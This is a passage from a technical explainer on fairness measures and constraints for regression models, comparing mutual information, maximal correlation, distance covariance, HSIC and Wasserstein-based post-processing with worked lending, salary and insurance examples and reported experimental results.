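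The same mutual information can correspond to different gaps in selection rates. For the lender's two groups, the mutual information is 0.09 nats and the largest gap is 16 points. Two normally distributed groups with equal spreads and the same mutual information would have averages about 0.9 standard deviations apart and a largest gap of about 35 points. Developers who care about selection rates should therefore measure the gaps directly, even if they train with a mutual-information penalty.

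### The measure ignores the size of a difference

Suppose a salary tool recommends 50,000 dollars to everyone in one group and 50,001 to everyone in the other. The salary reveals the group, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for equal-sized groups. It would also be 0.69 if the second group received 100,000 dollars. Reducing the difference from 50,000 dollars to one dollar would therefore not lower the penalty, and the penalty's gradient would not push the salaries closer together.

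This happens because mutual information depends only on which people receive the same prediction, not on how far apart the predictions are. *Transport Dependency* (2021) notes that rearranging the values of either variable leaves it unchanged. Suppose an insurer charges one group even amounts from 400 to 598 euros and the other odd amounts from 401 to 599, with each group spread evenly over its amounts. The mutual information is again at its maximum, although the groups' shares above any cutoff differ by at most one percentage point and their premiums at the same rank differ by one euro. Small mutual information therefore guarantees small gaps between the groups, but the gaps can also be small when it is large.

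Mutual information does not change under smooth, invertible transformations, so it ignores how far apart the predictions are. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) treats this as a defect and proposes a measure based on distances between values, while *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) counts the invariance as an attractive feature. An auditor, for example, gets the same answer for salaries and for their logarithms. Lenders who apply a cutoff also have a reason to prefer this invariance, because if one group is predicted 50,000 and the other 50,001, a cutoff between the two accepts one group and rejects the other. For salaries and premiums, where people experience the size of the difference, the invariance is a serious drawback, which the maximal correlation shares.

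The invariance has one benefit in training. Moving all predictions closer to the overall average by the same factor leaves mutual information unchanged, so a model cannot lower the penalty just by giving everyone nearly the same prediction, as it can with Berk and colleagues' individual penalty.

A one-dollar difference between groups adds much less mutual information when predictions vary within each group. If the standard deviation in each group is 1,000 dollars, the difference adds about 0.0000001 nats. The problem is therefore greatest for models that predict a few discrete prices or whose predictions vary very little within groups.

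### Why a continuous attribute is harder

The classifier requires A to be divided into groups. If A is age in days, or the percentage of a community's residents who are Black, few people or communities share a value. The developer then has to estimate the density of A given each prediction, a case that Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan left to future work.

Mutual information also has no finite maximum when the attribute A is continuous. It is infinite if the prediction determines A exactly, so dividing by the entropy of A no longer gives a scale from 0 to 1.

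Sorting the attribute into bins makes the measured mutual information depend on the choice of bins. The insurer in the second section charges a premium that falls from age 20 to 45 and rises symmetrically until 70. Splitting its customers at 45 gives two groups with the same distribution of premiums, so the mutual information is zero. Splitting them into five ten-year bands gives 1.05 nats. Without binning, the mutual information is infinite, because each premium corresponds to at most two ages.

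Xi and Yu replace the classifier with linear regressions that predict A and assume normally distributed errors. For independence, this gives −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between Ŷ and A. This is the exact mutual information if the two are jointly normal, but it is zero for the insurer's premium, so it has the same weakness as the linear penalty.

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer dependence from how closely the data points cluster, without assuming a shape for the distribution. Steinberg and colleagues considered general estimators of this kind too slow to use during training, but such estimators can be used for auditing. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses one to measure fairness and tests its stability by resampling the test data 1,000 times. For one method, the estimates varied by about 9% of their average on census data and 5%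 on crime data. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but they could still be consistently too high or too low.

Other methods for continuous attributes smooth over neighbouring values of A, divide A into groups or use the maximal correlation, according to *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026). The paper's own method aims only for mean parity.

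## Dependence measures that are zero only under independence

Mutual information is hard to estimate when the protected attribute A is numerical, such as age. Researchers have also built penalties from maximal correlation, distance covariance and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which are zero only when the prediction Ŷ and A are independent. All three can be used with a numerical attribute without dividing its values into groups.

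A small version of the U-shaped case from the second section shows how these measures differ. Let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Ŷ = A². The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0, the squared distance covariance is 8/81, and the maximal correlation is 1.

### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation is the highest correlation anyone can reach after transforming Ŷ by any function g and A by any function f:

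HGR(Ŷ, A) = max over f and g of correlation(g(Ŷ), f(A)).

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 in the example because f(A) = A² and g(Ŷ) = Ŷ are equal.

When Ŷ and A take only a few values, the maximal correlation can be computed exactly. It is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with the entry P(Ŷ, A) / √(P(Ŷ) × P(A)) for each combination of values. A singular value describes how far a matrix stretches vectors in one direction. The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1 and comes from constant functions.

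| | Ŷ = 0 | Ŷ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

The two columns are perpendicular and each has length 1, so both singular values are 1.

With two groups the calculation is simpler still. Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, show that for discrete predictions

HGR² = 1 − γ / (π₀π₁),

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares and γ is the smallest average squared error with which any function of Ŷ can predict A. The squared maximal correlation is therefore the share of the variance of A that the prediction explains. The same holds for continuous predictions. For the lender's groups, N(50, 5²) and N(50, 10²), the maximal correlation is 0.40, although the ordinary correlation is zero.

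A cutoff rule is one possible choice of g, so a small maximal correlation limits the gap in approval rates at every cutoff. The largest possible gap is HGR / (2√(π₀π₁)). A maximal correlation of 0.05 allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between equal-sized groups, and about 8 points if one group makes up 10% of people.

### Estimating it for numerical attributes

If A and Ŷ are both continuous, it is impossible to search every pair of functions. In 2019, Mary and colleagues proposed penalising an upper bound instead, the chi-squared divergence, computed from smoothed density estimates. Grari and colleagues object that the smoothing relies on a Gaussian kernel with a standard width, which may not suit all data.

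The bound can also be loose. For a jointly normal pair with correlation ρ, the squared maximal correlation is ρ² and the chi-squared divergence is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.1 these are almost equal, but at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. Grari and colleagues warn that penalising the chi-squared divergence may rule out useful models.

They estimate the maximal correlation directly with two neural networks, one for f and one for g. At each step they rescale the outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch, and update the networks to raise the average product of the outputs. They then update the regression model to lower that average. With unlimited data this estimate can only be too low, because the networks cannot represent every function. With limited data it can also be too high.

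### Three criticisms and an alternative based on averages

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, make three criticisms of maximal correlation.

1. Unrestricted transformations overfit finite samples. If everyone in the data has a different value of A, the function that assigns each person's prediction to their value of A gives a correlation of 1, even if the two are independent. Estimators avoid this only through smoothing widths or network designs, whose effect on the result is hard to interpret.
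2. It cannot isolate shifts in the average. If predictions become more spread out with age while their average stays constant, the maximal correlation is positive. Giuliani and colleagues argue that a legitimate third attribute might explain the spread, and that sometimes only the average matters.
3. It ignores scale. A premium that rises by one cent per year of age has a maximal correlation of 1 with age, and so does one that rises by 100 euros per year.

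The third criticism also applies to mutual information. Whether the second criticism holds depends on how the predictions are used, because a difference in spread alone can decide who gets a loan, as in the lender's example.

Their alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), measures how well chosen functions of A predict Ŷ. With powers of A up to order k, the developer fits

Ŷ ≈ constant + c₁A + c₂A² + … + cₖAᵏ

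by least squares and adds up the absolute values of c₁ to cₖ. At order 1 this is

|Cov(Ŷ, A) / Var(A)|,

the slope of the best-fitting straight line. With two groups, the slope is the gap between their averages. In the first section's salary table it is 5 / 0.25 = 20 thousand dollars.

Order-1 GeDI is thus a covariance penalty on another scale, so it is zero whenever the covariance is zero. Order 2 detects the dependence in the example, where c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1. But no order detects the lender's difference in spread, because A is coded 0 or 1, which makes A² equal to A, and higher powers add nothing. The sum also depends on the units of A, since a slope per year is a tenth of a slope per decade.

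GeDI's main advantage is that a developer can cap each coefficient separately, for example to let premiums rise steadily with age while forbidding any curve. The measure is also in the units of the prediction, so a 100-euro difference in premiums gives a larger value than a one-cent difference.

### Polynomials in place of neural networks

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, address the first criticism of maximal correlation by restricting f and g to polynomials. The user chooses the two degrees, and a numerical solver finds the coefficients. The result is the same on every run, while the neural estimate varied strongly across 30 random seeds. Raising a degree can never lower the estimate, and on three benchmark data sets degrees above about 3 added little.

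A faster version transforms only one of the two variables at a time and takes the larger of the two results. It needs only least squares, which ran nearly 100 times faster than the general solver. It misses relations such as a circle, where neither variable is a function of the other.

In a simulation with noisy points around a circle, the neural method overestimated the correlation. Its transformations were jagged, and the correlation they produced dropped on new points from the same distribution. Degree-2 polynomials gave the most stable result in this simulation.

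When the functions are restricted, zero no longer implies independence. The polynomial estimate is zero whenever every allowed power of A is uncorrelated with every allowed power of Ŷ. Degree 2 is enough to detect the lender's difference in spread, but detecting the difference between the previous section's two groups, which have equal averages and equal variances, requires degree 4. The third criticism also applies to the polynomial method, because it still reports a correlation.

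### Distance covariance

Distance covariance measures whether people who are far apart in A also tend to be far apart in Ŷ. Székely and colleagues introduced it in 2007. Take three people drawn independently, and let one, two and no primes mark their values. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, write the squared distance covariance as

E[|Ŷ − Ŷ′| × |A − A′|] − 2E[|Ŷ − Ŷ′| × |A − A″|] + E|Ŷ − Ŷ′| × E|A − A′|.

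If Ŷ and A have finite variance, this measure is zero exactly when they are independent. The table gives the distances for the example with Ŷ = A².

| Values of A for two people | Probability | Distance in A | Distance in Ŷ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | 2/9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and 1 | 2/9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

1. The average product is 4/9.
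2. The second term uses each person's average distance from everyone else. For A = −1 and A = 1 this is 1 in A and 1/3 in Ŷ, and for A = 0 it is 2/3 in both. The average product of the two is (1/3 + 4/9 + 1/3) / 3 = 10/27.
3. The overall average distances are 8/9 in A and 4/9 in Ŷ, and their product is 32/81.

The squared distance covariance is 4/9 − 20/27 + 32/81 = 8/81, or about 0.10. The squared distance covariance of A with itself is 40/81, and that of Ŷ with itself is 16/81. Dividing 8/81 by the square root of their product gives a squared distance correlation of 0.32. Unlike maximal correlation, distance correlation can be below 1 even when A determines Ŷ.

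For two groups, the formula simplifies to

4(π₀π₁)² × ∫ (F₀(z) − F₁(z))² dz,

where F₀ and F₁ are the groups' distribution functions. It therefore adds up the squared gaps between the distribution functions at all cutoffs, while the KS distance records only the largest gap. For the lender the result is 0.114.

Computing the measure from a sample takes two tables, one with the distances in Ŷ between all pairs of people and one with the distances in A. In *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, Huang and Liu (2024) subtract the row average and the column average from every entry, add back the overall average, multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the result. These steps can run in parallel as matrix operations. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of people, so a batch of 1,000 requires a million distances per table.

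In small batches this simple estimate is too high. If Ŷ and A are independent, it averages (n − 1)/n² × E|Ŷ − Ŷ′| × E|A − A′| instead of zero. With a batch of 32 and predictions spread like the lender's, this average is 0.13, more than the true value of 0.114 for the lender's dependent predictions. The bias is proportional to the spread of the predictions, so a penalty based on this estimate pushes a model toward giving everyone similar predictions. Lee and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both use a corrected estimate that averages zero under independence and can therefore be slightly negative.

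### The kernel measure HSIC

HSIC replaces distances with similarities. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are, such as the Gaussian kernel

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / (2h²)),

which is 1 for equal values and close to zero for values much further apart than the width h. With a kernel k for predictions and a kernel l for the attribute, HSIC is

E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′) × l(A, A′)] − 2E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′) × l(A, A″)] + E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′)] × E[l(A, A′)].

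The choice of kernel determines what HSIC can detect. If both kernels multiply their two inputs, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance, so it is zero in the example with Ŷ = A². Baharlouei and colleagues warn that HSIC can be zero even under strong dependence unless the kernels are "universal", meaning rich enough to approximate any continuous function. The Gaussian kernel is universal. Distance covariance is closely related to HSIC. With the kernel ½(|u| + |v| − |u − v|) for both variables, HSIC equals exactly a quarter of the squared distance covariance.

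The width h still matters. The table compares the lender's groups with a pair of groups that differ only by a shift of 4 points. The groups are equal in size, and A is coded 0 and 1. The HSIC kernel for A is the product of its two inputs.

| Measure | N(50, 5²) and N(50, 10²) | N(48, 8²) and N(52, 8²) |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC, width 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| HSIC, width 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0026 |
| HSIC, width 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |
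| Squared distance covariance | 0.114 | 0.140 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.40 | 0.24 |

With a kernel width of 5, the difference in spread counts more than twice as much as the shift, but with a width of 100 it counts about a fortieth as much. Too wide a kernel therefore gives something close to a covariance penalty. Distance covariance has no width to choose, which Shi and colleagues give as a reason for using it. Maximal correlation and distance covariance also rank the pairs of groups differently, so the choice of measure may change which model a developer picks.

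### Several attributes at once

Lee and colleagues use distance covariance to jointly protect several attributes of different types. Adding up the distance covariances between Ŷ and each attribute would miss fairness gerrymandering, where predictions depend on a combination of attributes but not on any single one. They compare two penalties that avoid this problem.

Concatenated distance covariance (CCdCov), their own proposal, treats all of a person's attributes as one list of numbers and measures the distance covariance between that list and Ŷ. In the second section's example of gerrymandering, black men and white women receive 60 and everyone else receives 40. Code race and gender as 0 or 1. Two random people differ in exactly one attribute half the time, and are then at distance 1 with predictions 20 apart. A quarter of the time they differ in both, and are at distance √2 with equal predictions.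 Everyone has the same average distance from others, so the formula reduces to the average product minus the product of the averages:

10 − 10 × (0.5 + 0.25 × √2) = 1.46.

The separate distance covariances for race and gender are both zero.

Joint distance covariance (JdCov), which Chakraborty and Zhang introduced in 2019, measures all dependence among Ŷ and the attributes, including dependence among the attributes themselves, so if age and ethnicity are related in the data, no change to the predictions can bring JdCov to zero. Lee and colleagues expect this to make training unstable at high penalty weights.

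They trained neural networks with both penalties on two data sets. The COMPAS training set contains about 5,000 defendants, and the model predicted reoffending within two years, with sex, ethnicity (four categories) and age as protected attributes. The second data set contains 100,000 motor insurance policies, and the model predicted the number of property damage claims, with sex and ten regions as protected attributes. The insurance model did not receive sex or region as inputs. The table shows results on test data. Poisson deviance measures prediction error for counts, and the variance columns give the share of the predictions' variance that comes from differences between the average predictions of the combined subgroups.

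| Penalty | COMPAS: correct predictions | COMPAS: variance between subgroups | Insurance: Poisson deviance | Insurance: variance between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 25.0% | 0.545 | 8.1% |
| CCdCov | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.549 | 0.6% |
| JdCov | 64.6% | 10.5% | 0.554 | 0.6% |

On the insurance data, the penalties removed most of the difference between subgroups while increasing the deviance by less than 2%. CCdCov was consistently more accurate than JdCov at the same level of fairness. On COMPAS, JdCov was more accurate at mild penalty weights. The instability also appeared on COMPAS but was small. As the weight rose from 40 to 80, the divergence between subgroups' predictions increased from 0.0191 to 0.0196 under JdCov but kept falling under CCdCov.

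### Choosing the penalty strength

Distance covariance depends on the scale of the data, so a penalty weight that works for one data set may do nothing for another. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from weights of about the same size as the unpenalised model's prediction loss divided by its distance covariance. They then proceed in steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the data for the final test.
2. Choose the network's design on the remaining data without a penalty.
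3. Split the remaining data 70/30, train on the larger part with a range of weights, and evaluate each model on the smaller part.
4. Plot fairness against accuracy, choose a weight, retrain the model and test it once.

In step 3 they measure fairness with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each subgroup's predictions and everyone's predictions. They reject the variance between subgroup averages because it can be zero when the distributions differ. They also reject p-values from independence tests, because in a large sample even a negligible dependence becomes statistically significant and would lead the developer to choose too strong a penalty. For COMPAS they tried weights from 0 to 80 and chose 25 for CCdCov and 10 for JdCov, which gave nearly the same divergence. They call this choice arbitrary because there is no rule for how much unfairness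 is acceptable.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in this form is the mutual information between Ŷ and the subgroup, so the previous section's bound applies to it. The CCdCov penalty reduced it on test data from 0.188 to 0.030 for COMPAS and from 0.0282 to 0.0018 for insurance. If these values are in nats, the bound at 0.0018 still allows a subgroup with 5% of customers to differ from everyone else by up to 14 percentage points in the share of predictions above some cutoff. At 0.030, it allows a subgroup with 10% of defendants to differ by up to 41 points. The real gaps may be much smaller, but the divergence alone can't confirm that.

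### Why a small value is weaker evidence than zero

A value of zero means independence for all these measures, provided the kernels are rich enough, but a small positive value means different things for different measures. Suppose a model predicts 50 for everyone in one group and 50.01 for everyone in another group of the same size. The squared distance covariance is 0.0025, about a fiftieth of the lender's, but the maximal correlation is 1, and a cutoff of 50.005 would approve everyone in one group and no one in the other.

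Shi and colleagues prove a bound that explains this. Let h be any function that turns a prediction into a decision or a payment, and let M measure how sharply h changes. The gap between the two groups' averages of h is then at most

M / (2π₀π₁) × √(squared distance covariance).

For a single numerical prediction, M² is the integral of the squared slope of h. If the chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over w points, M = 1/√w. With equal-sized groups and a squared distance covariance of 0.001, the gap is at most 2 percentage points when approval rises over 10 points, and 6 when it rises over 1 point. For a sharp cutoff, M is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is proportional to the square root of the squared distance covariance, so halving the bound requires reducing the squared distance covariance by a factor of four.

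The true maximal correlation limits the gap at a sharp cutoff, but an estimate of it may not, because neural and polynomial estimates search a restricted set of functions and can miss dependence that a lender's cutoff would expose. A distance covariance near zero in a sample may also reflect too few people rather than independence. With enough data, a test can show that a small value is not zero. Lee and colleagues' penalised COMPAS models had much smaller differences between subgroups than before, but tests still rejected independence with p-values close to zero. They expected this because they had chosen the penalty weights to reduce disparities without losing too much accuracy.

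### Constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

A flexible model can satisfy a fairness penalty on its training data without satisfying it for other people, just as it can memorise outcomes. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* by training neural networks on COMPAS with and without fairness penalties, including an HSIC penalty. They compared the gap between men's and women's average predictions in training and test data. The gap was larger on test data for every method, especially with few training examples. With some penalties, the difference between the training and test gaps was twice as large as without a penalty.

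They also derive upper limits on the expected difference. One of these limits grows with how much the trained model depends on the particular people in the training data, and with

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 1,000 people, this sum is 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.020 if one group has only 50 members.

This suggested a simple remedy of drawing half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, balancing reduced the HSIC-penalised model's gap between men and women on test data from 0.098 to 0.008. With 250 examples, it reduced the gap only from 0.101 to 0.059. Overfitting cannot fully explain the gap without balancing, because that gap barely changed when the training data grew tenfold. For two groups, HSIC contains the factor (π₀π₁)², so balanced batches also strengthen the penalty, by a factor of 2.4 if the smaller group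 makes up 20% of people. These experiments cover classifiers with a two-valued attribute and measure only average gaps.

Giuliani and his co-authors provide evidence for regression with a numerical protected attribute. In both of their papers, models predict violent crime in the Communities and Crime data. The protected attribute is the percentage of residents who are Black in the GeDI paper and the percentage who are white in the polynomial paper. The table shows the constrained measure on the training and held-out communities, averaged over five splits. GeDI values are fractions of the value in the original data.

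| Model and constraint | Training | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, order-5 GeDI | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Random forest, order-5 GeDI | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, maximal correlation at most 0.3 (neural estimate) | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Neural network, maximal correlation at most 0.3 (polynomial estimate) | 0.28 | 0.37 |

In training, the first model's predictions depended on race much less than the original outcomes did, but on held-out communities they depended on it about as much. The constraint still helped, because the same network scored 1.78 without it. However, the constraint also reduced the share of variance in crime that the model explained on held-out data from 58% to 32%. Part of the increase in the last two rows may come from the estimator, which searches for the best transformations and so overstates dependence more in small samples. Each held-out set contains only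 about 400 communities.

More data helps, but a limit met in training can still fail on new data. In the polynomial paper, limits on maximal correlation held on new data for two larger US census data sets. The correlation was 0.19 in both training and held-out data for one, and 0.36 in both for the other. Lee and colleagues also found similar fairness in training and test data for their insurance model. But when Giuliani and colleagues constrained order-5 GeDI for age on a census data set, one random forest had a GeDI of 0.20 in training and 1.13 on held-out people. Without the constraint, the forest classified every training example correctly, so it was flexible enough to memorise the people on whom the constraint was imposed.

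## Giving every group the same distribution of predictions

A developer who trains with a dependence penalty has to guess the penalty's weight and then interpret whatever small dependence value remains. Two other methods aim directly at equal distributions. One limits the gap between the groups' distribution functions at every threshold during training. The other adjusts predictions after training, without changing the model, by replacing each one with the value that matches its rank within its group in a distribution shared by all groups.

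### Limiting the gap at every threshold

In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues turned the KS limit into a family of yes/no problems by rounding predictions to a grid. They scale outcomes and predictions to between 0 and 1, so rounding to N evenly spaced values changes each person's loss by at most 1/N.

For each person and each grid point z, a classifier answers whether the prediction should be at least z. When the loss is half the squared error, the cost of a yes is

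z − Y.

For a person with an outcome of 0.6, a yes has a cost of −0.1 at z = 0.5 and 0.1 at z = 0.7. A model that predicts Ŷ gives a yes at every grid point up to Ŷ. On a fine grid, its average cost is close to (Ŷ − Y)²/2 − Y²/2. The last term does not depend on the prediction, so the model with the lowest total cost also has the lowest squared error.

The algorithm then enforces fairness by changing the costs:

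1. Train a model on the current costs.
2. For each group and grid point, compare the share of the group at or above that point with the share of the whole population.
3. Where a group's share is too high by more than the slack, raise the cost of a yes at that point for its members and lower it for everyone else. Where the share is too low, do the reverse.
4. Repeat until further rounds would change little, and keep the models from all rounds. To make a prediction, pick one of them at random.

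The random choice improves the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but two identical applicants may receive different predictions.

With 40 grid points, a training set of 24,000 people becomes nearly a million rows, so Agarwal and colleagues also offer a shortcut that gives each person an adjusted target and fits an ordinary regression to it. For the full algorithm, they prove that the excess loss and the excess violation shrink as the data grow, at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. The guarantee on each group's violation is weaker for smaller groups.

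Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with a grid of 40 values on predictions of income, law school grades and violent crime. On the two regression tasks, grades and crime, it matched or beat a linear model whose predictions had zero correlation with the attribute. On the income data, where the model predicted the probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars, a method that enforced parity at only one threshold did slightly better. They attribute this to their shortcuts.

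The grid remains a weakness. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* objects that the grid introduces approximation error and another setting to tune. *Fair regression via plug-in estimator and recalibration with statistical guarantees* (2020) describes a related method that also uses a grid but has an explicit formula for the best fair prediction. For squared error, there is a formula that needs no grid.

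### Same rank, same prediction

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived the most accurate rule that satisfies independence when the developer may use A. Another team reached a similar result independently at about the same time. For a person in group a with prediction Ŷ, the rule has two steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group, u = Fₐ(Ŷ).
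2. Replace the prediction with the weighted average of all groups' predictions at that rank.

For two groups with population shares π₀ and π₁, the new prediction is

π₀Q₀(u) + π₁Q₁(u),

where Q₀ and Q₁ are the groups' quantile functions. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so the new predictions have the same distribution in every group. Mathematicians call this shared distribution the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions.

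In the salary table of the first section, the two groups are the same size, so the rule takes the midpoint at each rank.

| Share of the group at or below this rank | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 | Both groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 1.00 | 60 | 90 | 75 |

The total salary bill stays at 400,000 dollars. It also stays the same when the groups differ in size, but salaries in the smaller group change more. Suppose 80% of employees are men, and a man and a woman at the same rank would earn 60,000 and 50,000 dollars. Both receive 58,000 dollars instead, so she gains 8,000 and he loses 2,000. There are four men for every woman, so the men's losses offset her gain.

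The lender's predictions follow N(50, 5²) in group 0 and N(50, 10²) in group 1. Averaging the two groups' quantile functions gives N(50, 7.5²), which becomes the distribution of predictions in both groups. A prediction of 60 is two standard deviations above the average in group 0 and one in group 1, so it becomes 65 in group 0 and 57.5 in group 1. With a cutoff of 60, the lender now approves 9.1% of each group instead of 2.3% of group 0 and 15.9% of group 1, and the approval rates also match at every other cutoff.

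### Why this rule is the most accurate

Suppose Ŷ is the best possible prediction from the features and A. Its errors average zero among people with the same features and group, so the average squared error of any other rule g is that of Ŷ plus the average of (Ŷ − g)². The best fair rule therefore gives every group the same distribution of predictions while changing Ŷ as little as possible, as measured by that average.

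Within a group, the cheapest way to do this is to keep people in order. Take two people with predictions x₁ < x₂ who are to receive the values q₁ < q₂. Giving the lower value to the person with the higher prediction adds

2(x₂ − x₁)(q₂ − q₁)

to the total squared movement, which is never negative. The cost of a shared distribution is thus the squared distance between its quantile function and each group's, weighted by the groups' shares. At any single rank, the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to Q₀(u) and Q₁(u) is their weighted average. These averages increase with u, so together they form a valid quantile function.

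For two groups, the added error is

π₀π₁ × W₂²,

where W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the average squared gap between the groups' predictions at the same rank. In the lender's example W₂ is 5, so the average squared error rises by 25/4 = 6.25, from 93.75 to 100.

The average squared gap equals the squared mean gap G² plus the variance of the gap across ranks. Multiplying both terms by π₀π₁ gives the two parts of the mean squared change in the predictions. The first part, π₀π₁G², comes from equalising the averages by shifting every prediction in a group by the same amount. The second part comes from going from mean parity to independence. In the salary table, the gaps are 20, 20, 10 and 30, so the two parts are 100 and 12.5. For the lender they are 0 and 6.25.

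The best prediction at each rank can change with the loss. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* covers several losses, assuming that a person's features and group affect the distribution of the outcome only through one number. For yes/no outcomes with the usual logarithmic loss, the weighted average at each rank is still best. For counts such as insurance claims, the rule averages the expected counts, not their logarithms. With absolute error, the best value at each rank is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcome distributions, and there is usually no formula for that median.

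### Estimating the ranks

Chzhen and colleagues need outcomes only to train the original model. For the adjustment, they take people with known features and groups but unknown outcomes, and split each group's sample in half. They use one half to estimate the distribution function of the group's predictions and the other to estimate the quantile function. For each new person, they find the relative rank of the person's prediction in the first half of their group, then average the predictions at that rank in the second halves of all groups.

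It also adds a tiny random number to every prediction to break ties, because ties can make the results erratic. If a model predicts 50 for everyone in group 0 and spreads its predictions for group 1 evenly from 40 to 60, the members of group 0 receive random values between 45 and 55.

The adjusted predictions can only be as fair as the estimated ranks are accurate. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error. With n people from a group, the probability that the measured distribution function is off by more than t at any point is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

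t = √(ln 40 / (2n)),

which is 0.043 for 1,000 people. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 people per group. At a single cutoff that 9% of a group exceeds, 1,000 people give a standard error of about 0.009.

Chzhen and colleagues use the inequality to prove that the expected KS distance after the adjustment is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. This bound holds for any original model, so a poor one reduces accuracy but not fairness. The bound is loose, at 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.02 for 100,000. In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Fukuchi (2025) proves that adjusting an ordinary model afterwards can reach the best possible error rate under independence, as long as the adjustment is easier to learn than the regression.

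Chzhen and colleagues compared the rule with several earlier methods, training on 70% of each data set and testing on the other 30%. The table shows the average squared error and the KS distance on the test data for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Data set | No constraint | Limit on the KS distance (Agarwal and colleagues) | Same rank, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
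| Violent crime, 1,994 communities | 0.020, KS 0.45 | 0.029, KS 0.13 | 0.033, KS 0.08 |
| Law school grades, 20,649 students | 0.046, KS 0.11 | 0.050, KS 0.04 | 0.064, KS 0.02 |
| School grades, 649 students | 3.59, KS 0.45 | 3.87, KS 0.07 | 4.18, KS 0.02 |

The rank rule came closer to independence on every data set but was less accurate each time, so the table does not show that either method is better. The smallest distances are also hard to distinguish from chance. Each crime test set contains about 300 communities per group, and two samples of that size from the same distribution have an average KS distance of about 0.07, so the rule's 0.08 is about what exact independence would give. For the 649 students, both adjusted distances are below the 0.12 that chance would typically produce, so they are little evidence of which method came closer to independence.

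On the crime data, almost all of the increase in mean squared error comes from equalising the groups' average predictions. The outcome averaged 0.35 in one group of communities and 0.13 in the other. If the predictions reproduce that gap, equalising their averages adds about 0.22²/4 = 0.012 to the error, and the observed increase from giving both groups the same distribution was 0.013. On this data set, independence therefore adds little error beyond what mean parity adds.

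### Allowing a limited gap

Exact independence may reduce accuracy more than a developer will accept. Wang and colleagues instead limit the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' predictions to a tolerance ε. They use three versions of the distance, all based on the gaps between the two groups' predictions at the same rank. W₁ is the average absolute gap, W₂ is the root-mean-square gap defined above, and W∞ is the largest gap.

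With two groups and squared error, the best rule never changes the weighted average at each rank, because changing it would add error without narrowing the gap. Only the gap changes:

- Under a limit on W₁, the rule subtracts the same amount from the size of every gap and closes the gaps smaller than that amount. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- Under a limit on W₂, it multiplies every gap by the same factor, ε/W₂.
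- Under a limit on W∞, it cuts every gap larger than ε down to ε and leaves the others alone.

The table shows the lender's groups with a tolerance of 1. Each gap is group 1's prediction minus group 0's at the same rank. Gaps below the median have the opposite sign from those above it.

| | No limit | W₁ at most 1 | W₂ at most 1 | W∞ at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the 75th percentile | 3.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
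| Gap at the 90th percentile | 6.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Gap at the 97.7th percentile | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Added squared error | 0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Limiting W₂ to 1 changes the standard deviations from 5 and 10 to 7 and 8. The lender then approves 7.7% of group 0 and 10.6% of group 1 at a cutoff of 60. Limiting W₁ makes the groups identical in the middle 63% of ranks but leaves a wide gap among the highest predictions, where a strict lender sets the cutoff. A developer who knows which ranks matter could also constrain only those.

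A limit on W∞ gives some protection at sharp cutoffs. If predictions at the same rank in two groups never differ by more than 1 point, the difference in approval rates cannot exceed the share of a group whose predictions lie within 1 point on one side of the cutoff. If W∞ is at most ε, the premiums or salaries of people at the same rank in the two groups differ by at most ε, which is often easier to explain than a KS distance.

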